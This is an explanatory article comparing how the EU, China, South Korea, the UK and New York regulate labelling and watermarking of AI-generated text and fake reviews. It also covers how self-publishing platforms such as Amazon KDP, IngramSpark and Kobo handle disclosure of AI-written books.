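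Bontcheva and colleagues suggest placing the label above the text, near the headline or in a colophon at the beginning. The label must prominently show "AI" in capitals, and readers must be able to recognise it without clicking on anything. A publisher may label only the part that AI generated or manipulated, where appropriate. If the text is only a few words long and a label would make it hard to read, a notice elsewhere on the screen is enough.

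The code supplies a free EU icon in three versions. One shows only "AI" so that publishers can add their own explanation, and the other two add the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several EU countries, the versions with an added word were significantly clearer and more noticeable. The tests also covered perceived authenticity and trust. The code presents the label as information about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

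Under these placement rules, book buyers may not see a label in a first-page colophon until after they have paid. The Act requires disclosure by the reader's first exposure to the text, and neither the guidelines nor the code clearly requires a label on the sales page, though consumer law might. The European Commission notes that EU consumer law requires traders to explain a product's main characteristics before a sale, and that the use of AI may be one of them for an AI-driven service such as a chatbot subscription. The same reasoning could apply to a book written entirely by a chatbot, but the Commission does not say so.

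### Marking text for software

Article 50(2) places a separate duty on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. They must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as is technically feasible.

The duty to mark covers ordinary AI-generated text on any subject, including novels and product descriptions that need no label. It does not cover standard editing or other changes that leave the substance intact. The European Commission treats grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation as exempt. Summaries need marking, as does paraphrasing that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. The hiker from the first section could therefore have a chatbot correct her own review without the result needing a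 mark, but if the chatbot turns her page of notes into a finished review, its provider should generally mark it.

Providers need not mark AI translations, but a publisher that posts an unreviewed one about a public matter may still have to label it. The Commission lists an AI-supported translation of an article, checked by a person, among the texts that qualify for the editorial exception, and translations would not need that exception if they never needed a label.

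Marking text is technically harder than marking images. Plain text carries no metadata, so Bontcheva and colleagues accept a watermark alone for text on a web page or in a chat. For text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document, they generally require both a watermark and digitally signed metadata. Texts shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) need no watermark, because current methods cannot mark them reliably. Many customer reviews are shorter than that, so a company could generate thousands of short fake reviews with an AI system that complies fully with the code, and none of them would carry a mark.

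Shoppers may be unable to check longer texts either. Providers that sign the code must offer a free way to detect their marks, but they may restrict the detector for text watermarks to verified experts, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because its results can be misleading. The restriction is meant to end once better detectors are available. Tech Policy Press points out that the code arrived before common testing standards, so providers will at first judge their marks largely by internal tests.

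Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) describes this grace period as part of the AI Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act. The grace period covered only machine-readable marking, so publishers have had to label text since 2 August, even if they generated it with an older system.

### What signing the code changes

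The code dates from 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the Act. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the code, will review it at least every two years.

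The European Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have judged the code adequate. Authorities will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. However, following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply. The Commission suggests that they compare their measures with those in the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

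By 18 November 2026, the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The section on labels had 219 signatories, including several Lithuanian and Greek news sites (among them 15min, Delfi and Dimokratia.gr), many advertising agencies, the airline group Lufthansa and the European Court of Auditors. Amazon had signed neither section. As an online shop, it would not have to label its customers' books in any case, but it might have to label text that it generates itself.

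The list of signatories is a poor guide to how much AI-generated text is labeled. A company that reviews everything it publishes can sign without ever labeling a text, and an anonymous network of websites has little to gain from signing.

### Fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of Article 50. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain. The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower of the two applies.

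For a large media group with a turnover of €900 million, the calculation is

3% × €900,000,000 = €27,000,000.

This is more than €15 million, so the maximum is €27 million. For a small publisher with a turnover of €300,000, it is

3% × €300,000 = €9,000.

This is less than €15 million, so the maximum fine is €9,000. Actual fines may be much lower, because authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional, and how far the company cooperated.

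The lower limit protects small businesses from ruin over a missing notice, but it also weakens the deterrent for a one-person business that publishes hundreds of unreviewed books. That business's maximum fine would be about eleven days' turnover, which may be less than the cost of reviewing the books.

### The EU bans on fake reviews

EU law addresses invented customers, a problem that labels do not solve, through the *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* (2005). The directive governs how businesses treat consumers, and each member state applies it through national law. An amending directive added two bans on review fraud in 2022. Traders and lawyers often call it the Omnibus Directive, but it is a different law from the AI Omnibus.

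Make Influence, an influencer-marketing company, summarises both bans. Point 23b of the directive's first annex prohibits a business from claiming that reviews come from people who bought or used a product, unless it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. Point 23c prohibits submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote a product, commissioning someone else to submit them, and misrepresenting genuine ones.

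Both points are on a blacklist of practices that are always considered misleading under the law, so an authority does not have to show that a fake review was likely to change what a consumer bought. The US rule, by contrast, covers only material misrepresentations. Point 23b is also stricter on online shops than the US rule, since a European shop that advertises that its reviews come from "real buyers" has to check that they do.

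Both bans apply even when a notice correctly identifies an influencer's post as advertising. An AI label should make no difference either.

The amending directive also strengthened penalties and gave consumers harmed by unfair practices a right to individual remedies, according to a European Commission report on the directive. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued in *Turning Stars into Trust* (2025) that EU law only partly addresses fake and misleading reviews and that authorities do not enforce it sufficiently or consistently.

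### The five test texts under EU law

| Text | Does the text need a label under Article 50? | What else applies? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Supplement review by an invented customer | Possibly, if it makes health claims | The ban on false consumer reviews |
| B. Magazine buying guide by an invented expert | Only if its subject is of public interest and nobody competent reviewed it | The portrait probably needs a label |
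| C. Unreviewed, self-published book on climate change | Yes | Possibly a duty to inform buyers before the sale |
| D. Product description without health, safety or sustainability claims | No | The description must not mislead |
| E. Real customer's review, polished with AI | No | Nothing that concerns AI |

Text A is illegal with or without a label. If the invented customer writes that the supplement cured her arthritis, the review may also count as informing the public about health, and the seller would then have to label it. The seller could not rely on the editorial exception, because anyone who checked the facts would discover that the customer does not exist.

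Whether Text B needs a label depends on the product. A guide to blenders probably doesn't need one on its text, but a guide to car seats does unless a competent person has checked it. Either way, the magazine could keep the invented name, although it would probably have to label the face. The ban on false endorsements might apply to the guide if the magazine earns commission on sales, but its wording mainly concerns consumer reviews, and an invented expert is not clearly a consumer.

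Text C is one of the Commission's own examples. An AI-generated book on climate change, self-published in an online shop without review by anyone competent, does not qualify for the exception. The author's own review may not be enough, because a reviewer needs relevant knowledge of the subject. Judging by the Commission's wording, a review by the shop could count, but the shop has no duty to review the book.

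Text D falls outside the duty to label only while its claims remain ordinary. A seller who uses a chatbot to improve the description should therefore check whether it has added a phrase such as "non-toxic" or "eco-friendly", which could bring the page under the duty.

The customer in Text E is not a deployer, because she wrote about her own purchase in her private life. Someone who reviews products for a regular income would be a deployer. Even then, a review of hiking boots is unlikely to concern a matter of public interest, and the Commission does not treat standard editing, such as minor polishing of the reviewer's own words, as generating new content.

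## Rules in China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and New York

In the EU, a seller who uses a chatbot to write a product description has to work out whether it concerns a matter of public interest. China's labelling measures have no such test and no exception for text that an editor has checked. South Korea also regulates AI-generated text on any subject, but its rules apply to companies that offer AI services, not to most publishers. The United Kingdom bans fake reviews whether or not AI wrote them, and New York requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated people.

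### China's labels and the duties of platforms

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and several other ministries issued the measures in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, an official at the regulator presents labelling as a response to false information made with AI.

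China requires AI services to add both a visible label and machine-readable marking, according to AGORA's unofficial English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The visible label is mandatory only where the output could mislead or confuse the public, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*. This condition excludes little commercial text because the accompanying national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, lists chatbots and writing tools among the typical services that need labels. The duty depends on the type of service, so a chatbot must label product descriptions as well as medical advice.

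The label can appear at the beginning or end of the text, at a suitable point in the middle, or beside the text on the screen. It must either combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with a word for generation or synthesis, or be a superscript "AI". The standard requires a clear font and colour but sets no minimum size for labels on text. If the label comes at the end, someone could read a whole buying guide before learning that AI wrote it. The EU requires disclosure by the time the reader first sees the text.

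Files that users download or export must also contain the visible label. Zhipu AI's Qingyan chatbot adds a disclaimer to any text that users copy, according to a summary marked "AI generated, for reference only" in Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025).

The machine-readable part is a field called "AIGC" that the AI service writes into the file's metadata. The field identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the service's name or code and a unique number for the content. Watermarks are optional. Plain text pasted into a web page carries no metadata, so the measures also give platforms duties for content that arrives without it.

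| What the platform finds | What its label must tell readers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated | AI generated it | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | AI may have generated it | 2 |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The platform suspects that AI generated it | 3 |

Anyone who posts AI-generated content on a platform must declare it, and the platform must give users a way to do so and remind them about it. If a seller posts a generated review without declaring it, the platform is left to look for traces of AI, which are hard to find in a short, fluent text.

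Users can also ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label. The service may provide one if its user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and it must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The measures prohibit maliciously removing or faking labels, or supplying tools to do so. They set no penalties but refer authorities to other laws.

The measures reveal only one of the three facts a reader may be missing, which is that AI wrote the text. Readers get this information from the label, platforms from the user's declaration, and software from the metadata. A labeled text can still include an invented customer's name and story without disclosing that she is invented.

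### South Korea's duty on AI companies

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), the law firm Shin & Kim's guide to the act and its official guidelines, the duties apply to "AI business operators", companies that develop AI systems or use them to offer AI products and services. Someone who only publishes what an AI system produced is a "user" and has no such duties. The guide's example is a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora. By the same reasoning, a magazine can print a buying guide written by a chatbot without labelling it.

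The act covers text. An online shop that gives its sellers a tool for drafting product descriptions would probably be an AI business operator. The guidelines require document-drafting services to display a logo and notify people before they use the service, but not to label each on-screen result. If the user exports the text as a file, the header or metadata must identify it as AI-generated. A service that relies on metadata alone must also tell the user at least once.

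The notice therefore reaches the seller, who already knows that AI wrote the description, and shoppers see it only if the seller leaves it in the text. Shin & Kim point out that the act gives authorities no basis for penalising anyone except AI business operators for removing a mark. When they wrote in March 2026, a bill before the National Assembly would have imposed a labelling duty on those who publish advertisements.

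South Korea has a stricter rule for deepfakes, which must carry a notice that people can clearly recognise. The rule covers realistic sound, images and video but not text, and it too applies to the company that provides the AI service. South Korea's rules address AI authorship but not invented authors or invented experience.

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,400, according to PetaPixel's *South Korea's Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026). The government has announced a grace period of at least one year, so ordinary fines will not start before late January 2027. The US International Trade Administration says the science ministry is also generally deferring investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life.

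Companies have found the rules confusing. By September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) in the newspaper Electronic Times. A July bill would exempt simple editing with AI, such as colour correction, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) on the news site iNews24. Another bill would require AI developers to add machine-readable marks to output, and companies that build services on their AI to add labels that people can recognise.

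### The United Kingdom's ban on fake reviews

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews. The ban took effect on 6 April 2025, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, gave businesses three months to adapt, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA puts fake reviews and endorsements in UK under spotlight* (2025).

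The ban does not need to mention AI because the act defines a review as fake if it purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not. A review of an experience that a chatbot invented is therefore fake. If a chatbot writes a boot review from a real hiker's notes, the review is fake only if the chatbot adds something that did not happen.

The act also prohibits reviews that conceal an incentive, such as a free hotel stay. Both practices are automatically unfair, according to the CMA's *Online reviews and endorsements*, so the CMA does not have to show that a review changed what anyone bought. The agency can also fine businesses without going to court, and it has opened cases against five firms, according to LexisNexis' *Fake and misleading online reviews* (2026).

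Websites that publish reviews must also take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to prevent or remove fake ones, according to Business Companion, a guidance site for traders. This is stricter than the US rule, which exempts shops that only host reviews, and the EU rule, which requires checks only from businesses that claim their reviews come from real customers. It is also illegal to sell services that help traders break the ban, such as recruiting people to write fake reviews. A company that sold software for generating fake reviews in bulk would probably be liable for the same reason.

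The ban covers reviews that describe invented experiences, including those attributed to invented customers, who have had no experience to describe. It does not require disclosure when AI wrote a genuine review. The only disclosure readers receive is about payments and gifts.

### New York's synthetic performers

New York's law on synthetic performers has applied since 9 June 2026. A business that creates an advertisement for its goods or services must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer in it, if it actually knows one is there. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to Cooley's *New York Enacts 'Synthetic Performer' Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026). Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains that the duty applies even if nothing about the advertisement is misleading.

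New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digitally created asset intended to look like an "audiovisual and/or visual performance" by a human performer who is not recognizable as any real performer. Written words do not fit this definition, so an invented name, biography or testimonial needs no disclosure. The law exempts audio advertisements, as well as newspapers, websites and broadcasters that carry an advertisement made by someone else.

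An AI-generated portrait of an invented author is harder to classify. The words "and/or visual" suggest that a performer need not move or speak, and FRB Law's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* summarises the duty as telling consumers "when your model is AI-generated". But a court might not consider a headshot beside a byline a performance, because it shows only who supposedly wrote the text, whereas a model in a still photograph of a coat is posing for the advertisement.

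For the law to apply, the portrait must also appear in an advertisement by a business that deals in the product. A mattress shop that illustrates its sales page with an invented "sleep expert" is therefore at more risk than a magazine that reviews mattresses. When the law applies, the advertisement must disclose that the person pictured is synthetic, but not who wrote the text.

### New York's proposal for news

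A second New York measure, the FAIR News Act, would require a label on AI-generated text. It passed both chambers of the state legislature in June 2026 with bipartisan support, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet acted on it as of 4 November 2026, as NYPIRG's *Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate of Hundreds of Bills* (2026) shows. She has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and it would take effect 60 days after signing.

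The New York State Senate bill *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a label at the top of the page for news media content "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. "News media" includes magazines and websites that provide entertainment or sports reports, so the bill could apply to publications that also run buying guides. The attorney general could seek the same $1,000 and $5,000 penalties as in the performer law, and could ask a court to stop further violations without proving that anyone was harmed.

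New York's rule would exempt content eligible for copyright registration. Since US copyright protects only human authorship, this exemption depends on how much a person contributed to the wording or arrangement of the text, whereas the EU's editorial exception depends on whether a competent person checked the text. An editor who verified every fact in a chatbot's article but changed no words could therefore meet the EU test but not New York's. If the editor instead rewrote the article in their own words without checking it, the article could qualify only for New York's exemption.

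Journalists' unions support the bill. In *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, published by Ethics and Journalism, NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss argues that newsrooms are now free to change or ignore their own AI policies. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press replies that US law protects editorial speech more strongly than advertising, and that the bill would force news organisations to take a position on a public controversy. This difference makes the performer law easier to defend in court than the news bill.

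### Three test texts under these rules

| Rule | A. Supplement review by an invented customer | B. Magazine buying guide by an invented expert | D. Ordinary product description |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | Label | Label on the text and on the portrait | Label |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No duty for the seller | No duty for the magazine | No duty for the seller |
| UK ban on fake reviews | Illegal | Uncertain | Not covered |
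| New York's performer law | Words not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| FAIR News Act, if signed | Not covered | Label, unless eligible for copyright | Not covered |

Text A is a review attributed to a customer who does not exist. A Chinese seller who declares that AI may have written it has complied with the labelling measures, but the UK bans the review outright.

For Text B, the Chinese standard requires the lettering on an AI-generated image to be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, which is 20 pixels on a headshot 400 pixels square. It is less clear whether the guide itself needs a label if the magazine publishes it on its own website, because the duty to declare AI use applies to people who post on platforms. The magazine could ask the AI service for an unlabelled copy, but the service's user agreement would then make the magazine responsible for labelling.

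In the UK, the treatment of Text B depends on whether an expert's verdict in a magazine counts as a consumer review. If it does, the invented tests make it fake. If not, the CMA could still use the general ban on misleading consumers, but it would have to show that the invented expert was likely to affect what people bought.

China is the only one of the four jurisdictions that requires a label on Text D.

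### Should all AI-generated text carry a label?

The main objection to labelling all of it is that a label on almost everything tells readers very little. Suppose that 10% of AI-generated articles contain a serious error, compared with 5% of those that people write. If AI writes one article in ten, the share of all articles with an error is

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.5%.

If AI writes one article in ten, a label nearly doubles a reader's expected risk, from 5.5% to 10%. If AI writes nine in ten, a label raises it only from 9.5% to 10%. The absence of a label would then be more informative, because it would lower the expected risk to 5%, but only if publishers seldom omitted or removed labels.

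Vague rules can make the problem worse. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) predicts that news organisations unsure what "substantially" means would either "label everything defensively" or stop using AI. Defensive labelling would put the same notice on an article written by a chatbot and on one by a reporter who used AI to transcribe interviews.

Hochul raised a related objection in November 2026, when she vetoed a different bill that would have required every generative AI system to warn its users of possible errors. She called it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). She was concerned partly about artistic content that nobody expects to be factual.

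Defenders of a uniform rule can reply that it doesn't require anyone to judge what is of public interest. A Chinese seller doesn't have to consider whether a phrase such as "non-toxic" changes what the law requires, and an AI service can add the label automatically. Publishers also can't avoid a uniform rule by arguing that their subject is trivial.

The reply is sound about the subject of the text, but someone still has to judge how much AI involvement counts. China's standard covers services that "generate or edit text", which could include a tool that only corrects a customer's spelling. South Korean legislators are already trying to exempt simple editing.

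Uniformity makes most sense for machine-readable marking, because software can check every text and ignore the marks that do not matter. The EU already combines broad marking with narrower labelling. The objection to uniformity is stronger for labels that people read. If the same "AI" label appears on a kettle's colour options and on advice about preparing baby formula, it does not help a parent decide which one to check.

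## What self-publishing platforms require

Since September 2023, almost three years before the EU's labelling duty took effect, Amazon has required people who publish through KDP to tell it when their text is AI-generated. Like China's measures, the rule covers text on any subject. But Amazon does not show these disclosures to shoppers.

### The question at upload

Amazon introduced its disclosure rule on 6 September 2023 in a forum post quoted in The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*. Since then, publishers have had to tell Amazon about AI-generated content whenever they upload a new book or republish an edited one. Books published before the rule don't require disclosure unless they are edited and republished.

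The disclosure requirement covers text, translations and images, including cover art. A novelist who writes the whole book herself but uses an AI-generated cover image must still disclose the image.

Amazon KDP requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text but not AI-assisted text. If a publisher has a chatbot draft a gardening handbook and then spends three months rewriting it, she still has to tell Amazon, because KDP makes no exception for "substantial edits". If she writes the handbook herself and has a chatbot improve her sentences, the text is only AI-assisted and she doesn't have to disclose it, even though the finished book could contain about as much AI wording as the first.

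Plot outlines are a borderline case, as Holloway noted in *Self-Publishing News* when the rule appeared. Amazon treats brainstorming with AI as assistance if the author writes the text. A novelist who follows a chatbot's outline scene by scene but writes the scenes herself probably has nothing to disclose.

Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, compared Amazon's current KDP guidelines with 94 archived copies going back to 20 September 2023 and found the same wording on AI in all of them (*95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023*, 2026). This finding contradicts some trade articles, which reported that Amazon tightened the rule in 2026.

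In its original forum post, Amazon told publishers to "review and edit any AI tool outputs" to avoid copying protected works, according to Publishers Weekly's *Amazon issues new AI guidelines for its KDP platform*. The current guidelines make publishers responsible for verifying that their books follow Amazon's rules and do not infringe intellectual property rights, but do not specifically require anyone to check the facts.

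### What human editing changes

Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP) requires publishers to tell Amazon when AI wrote a text, even though human review can exempt the same text from the EU's labelling duty. For example, a publisher might have a chatbot write a guide to diabetes and a doctor check every fact. If someone also takes editorial responsibility for the guide, it needs no label in the EU, but the publisher must still disclose to Amazon that AI wrote it.

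Amazon's approach usefully prevents publishers from avoiding disclosure by claiming to have edited the text. However, the disclosure does not indicate quality, because the doctor's guide and an unchecked one both count as "AI-generated".

The *Content Guidelines* of IngramSpark, the book distributor Ingram's self-publishing service, exclude works created solely with generative AI. They allow works made mostly by humans, as well as AI-generated works that credit the AI properly and have had "significant and material human editorial review and contribution". IngramSpark does not define "significant", so publishers have to guess how much human work is enough.

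The table compares how the three rules treat a book on a matter of public interest.

| How the book was made | KDP | IngramSpark | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it and nobody reviewed it | Tell Amazon | Not accepted | Label |
| AI wrote it; an expert checked the facts but changed little | Tell Amazon | Uncertain | No label, if someone holds editorial responsibility |
| AI wrote it; the publisher rewrote much of it without checking the facts | Tell Amazon | Probably accepted, with credit to the AI | Label |
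| A person wrote it and AI corrected the spelling | Nothing to disclose | Accepted | No label |

### What happens to the answer

The Authors Guild, the main professional body for US writers, discussed AI-generated books with Amazon for months before the 2023 rule. It asked Amazon to identify these books on their sales pages, but Amazon had not agreed to this when the rule came out, according to the Guild's *Amazon’s New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content*. A source told Publishers Weekly at the time that this could change.

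Amazon was still keeping authors' AI disclosures private in March 2026, when Mary Rasenberger, the Authors Guild's chief executive, wrote that it "still refuses to make the info public". The publishing commentator Jane Friedman printed the letter in full in *My concerns about the Authors Guild Human Authored certification*. Trade blogs agree that shoppers do not see the disclosures. Writeo's *Amazon Is Actually Enforcing Its AI Disclosure Rule Now* adds that they do not affect a book's search ranking or royalties.

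A private disclosure can still be useful to a shop. Amazon could send declared books to its human reviewers, look more closely at accounts that upload many of them, or track how fast the number of declared books is growing. In 2023 the Authors Guild expected Amazon to use the answers to shape its policies, but Amazon has not explained in its guidelines what it does with them. A false answer also breaks the guidelines, giving Amazon a reason to remove the book if it finds out.

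KDP lets authors disclose their use of AI to Amazon without telling readers, which may encourage them to answer honestly. A publisher who expects a public label to reduce her sales has a reason to hide her use of AI, but she risks little by telling only Amazon. The romance novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, and advised other authors not to disclose their use of it, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026).

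None of this helps a buyer find out whether AI wrote a book. By contrast, James Daunt, the chief executive of the US bookshop chain Barnes & Noble, said in a television interview in May 2026 that the chain would stock an AI-written book if the cover said so, according to The Blog Herald's *Barnes and Noble's chief executive said he has no problem* (2026).

IngramSpark falls between the two. It asks about AI when a publisher sets up a title but, according to its *AI Disclosure and Attribution*, is "not actively providing this information to the market". But it also requires publishers to credit AI in the contributor data, where they name the author and illustrator. Each AI credit applies to the person listed just before it, so if an illustrator used AI, for example, the entry after her name can be "Assisted By – Generative AI". IngramSpark says these credits provide transparency for readers,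 though readers will benefit only if the shop displays them.

Apple Books asks publishers to disclose AI-generated content, but the distributor Draft2Digital does not, according to Wood's *KDP AI Content Policy*. This is a trade guide, so it is weaker evidence than the companies' own terms.

### Limits on volume

Amazon also limits how many books a publisher can upload, whether a person or AI wrote them. In September 2023 it lowered the limit to three new titles a day, though publishers could ask for an exception. Amazon said it had not "seen a spike" in publishing but wanted to prevent abuse, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles*.

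A limit of three titles a day allows 21 a week, more than almost any human author could need. Amazon later set a limit of ten titles. Holloway (2026) reported in *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* that Amazon cut this to two per format per week on 21 September 2026. A publisher can release two new books a week under this limit, each as an e-book, a paperback and a hardback. Amazon's announcement did not mention AI, but Holloway thinks AI-generated books are clearly the reason for such limits.

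Even if Hart began on 1 January 2025, publishing 370 novels by mid-November 2026 would mean an average of almost four a week. The new limit of two a week would have allowed her about 195 in that time. Writers still have an incentive to publish quickly within the limit, which allows eight or nine books a month. Hart told the Guardian that Amazon's algorithm "favours those who can produce a new book at least once a month", according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026).

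A cap is easier to enforce than a disclosure rule because Amazon can apply it automatically, without determining who wrote the book. But it is indiscriminate. A writer who wants to republish thirty of her old novels will need fifteen weeks, and the cap doesn't stop anyone from uploading a single unchecked AI-generated medical guide.

Rakuten Kobo, an e-book seller, rejected 45% of the titles submitted to its self-publishing platform in 2025, according to Lopes (2026) in *Kobo rejeita centenas de milhares de livros*. Most of the hundreds of thousands of rejected titles appeared to be AI-generated. One previously unknown publisher submitted about a thousand books, and Kobo concluded that the publisher was three language models mass-producing books.

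Kobo's chief executive, Michael Tamblyn, does not want to ban AI outright, because authors use it to organise research, find ideas and revise their text, and he thinks a ban could exclude worthwhile books. He worries mainly that mass-produced books will make human authors harder to find. Rejecting a book protects shoppers more directly than a private disclosure, because they never see it. But the 45% figure does not show how often Kobo rejected human writers by mistake.

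### Pen names and other people's names

Amazon's content guidelines do not prohibit pen names or require the named author to exist, but they do prohibit descriptions meant to mislead customers, whether in the book or on its sales page. A publisher who invents "Dr Lena Hart, climate scientist" to sell a book would therefore risk having it removed for the false credentials, even after telling Amazon that AI wrote the text.

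The guidelines are clearer about borrowed bylines, because publishers must respect other people's publicity and trademark rights. Friedman became a well-known example in August 2023, when she found books on Amazon under her name that she had not written. The Authors Guild cited her case when it welcomed the disclosure rule a month later. Disclosure would not have solved her problem, since a publisher could have truthfully reported the AI-generated text and still used her name.

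IngramSpark has a more specific rule against imitation, under which it may refuse books that mimic popular titles, including their covers and author names. The rule could catch a near copy such as "Jane Freedman", but it wouldn't cover an invented author whose name is original.

### The climate book on three platforms

Text C, the AI-written book on climate change that nobody reviewed, is allowed on KDP. The publisher must tell Amazon that AI wrote it, but Amazon does not tell buyers. The guidelines let Amazon remove the book if its description is misleading or its content typically disappoints customers. A fluent book with wrong figures for sea-level rise might not disappoint customers, because most would not notice the errors.

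IngramSpark's terms exclude the same book, and Kobo might reject it. If the publisher sells it to readers in the EU, the book also needs a visible label, and disclosing the AI use to Amazon does not meet that requirement.

### What is known about enforcement

Amazon says it enforces its guidelines with machine learning, other automation and human reviewers. It can ask for more information before a book goes on sale, and it notifies publishers when it removes a title so that they can appeal. In a statement to Fortune in September 2026, a spokesperson said Amazon acts against books that break the guidelines "whether AI-generated or not" (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*). The statement included no removal figures and no mention of action over undisclosed AI.

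According to the self-publishing blog Writeo, Amazon stepped up its checks in April 2026, began removing undisclosed AI-generated books without warning and suspended the accounts of repeat offenders. Neither Amazon nor any authors' organisation or major news outlet appears to have confirmed this.

The blogs are weak evidence. Writeo sells writing software and cites only other blogs. One of those blogs, Univers Studio's *Why KDP's AI Generated Content Policy Matters More Than Ever*, dates the disclosure question and the limit of three titles a day to 2024, although Amazon introduced them in 2023. Wood also describes a crackdown, but thinks it began in 2025. Amazon may well have removed some books for undisclosed AI use, but there is no good evidence of a sweep in April.

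Amazon does close authors' accounts. Umstattd (2026), in *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors*, describes authors who lost all their books and royalties at once, after an email that gave a vague reason or none. Because an author who receives such an email may not know whether AI was involved, it is hard for outsiders to establish how often Amazon punishes undisclosed AI.

Screening can go wrong, as when Ingram flagged and stopped distributing a guide to AI for writers and publishers by the consultant Thad McIlroy. McIlroy told Publishers Weekly that AI had touched about 1% of the text, mainly in demonstrations of chatbots (*How an AI-driven publishing model enabled Thad McIlroy's new book*). Ingram screens titles with automated rules but has promised not to let AI read the books, according to Publishers Weekly's *Human first human last* (2025). A system that cannot read the text may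 not be able to identify whether a book was written by AI or is just about it.

Traditional publishers have enforced their own expectations more visibly than self-publishing platforms. The German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of a novel by Thélyson Orélien, citing undisclosed use of generative AI. Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after similar allegations, which Ballard denied. These publishers handle far fewer books than Amazon, so they can investigate each one, but they can still be wrong. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) notes that many authors now fear false accusations from editors and readers, and false positives from detection software.

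### Certifying human authors instead

Since Amazon would not label AI-generated books, the Authors Guild began certifying human-written ones. It opened its "Human Authored" scheme to members in January 2025 and, in March 2026, to everyone who publishes books in the United States. Certification is free for members and costs others $10 per title. The author can then print the mark on the cover and use it in marketing, and readers can look the book up in a public database.

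The scheme is stricter than KDP about editing. Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows only a trivial amount of AI-generated text, such as corrections from a spelling or grammar checker. An author who has a chatbot rewrite whole sentences cannot use the mark, though Amazon would probably consider her text AI-assisted and not require disclosure. The Guild accepts AI for research and high-level outlining, but says that using it to develop characters and plot goes against the spirit of the scheme.

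Authors sign an agreement that the text is human-written, but the Guild does not test the books. Friedman argues that a certificate without independent verification is not meaningful. She worries less about scammers than about established authors who understate their use of AI. She also points out that no study has shown that the mark increases a book's market value.

Rasenberger replies that no detector is accurate enough, and that licence agreements are the standard way to enforce a trademark. The Authors Guild adds in its FAQ that publishers already rely on similar promises in book deals. An author who lies could face claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement and possibly consumer fraud. The Guild also verifies each author's identity and normally limits authors to ten titles a year. At that limit, certifying the thousand books that Kobo traced to three language models would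 take 100 verified people a full year's quota each.

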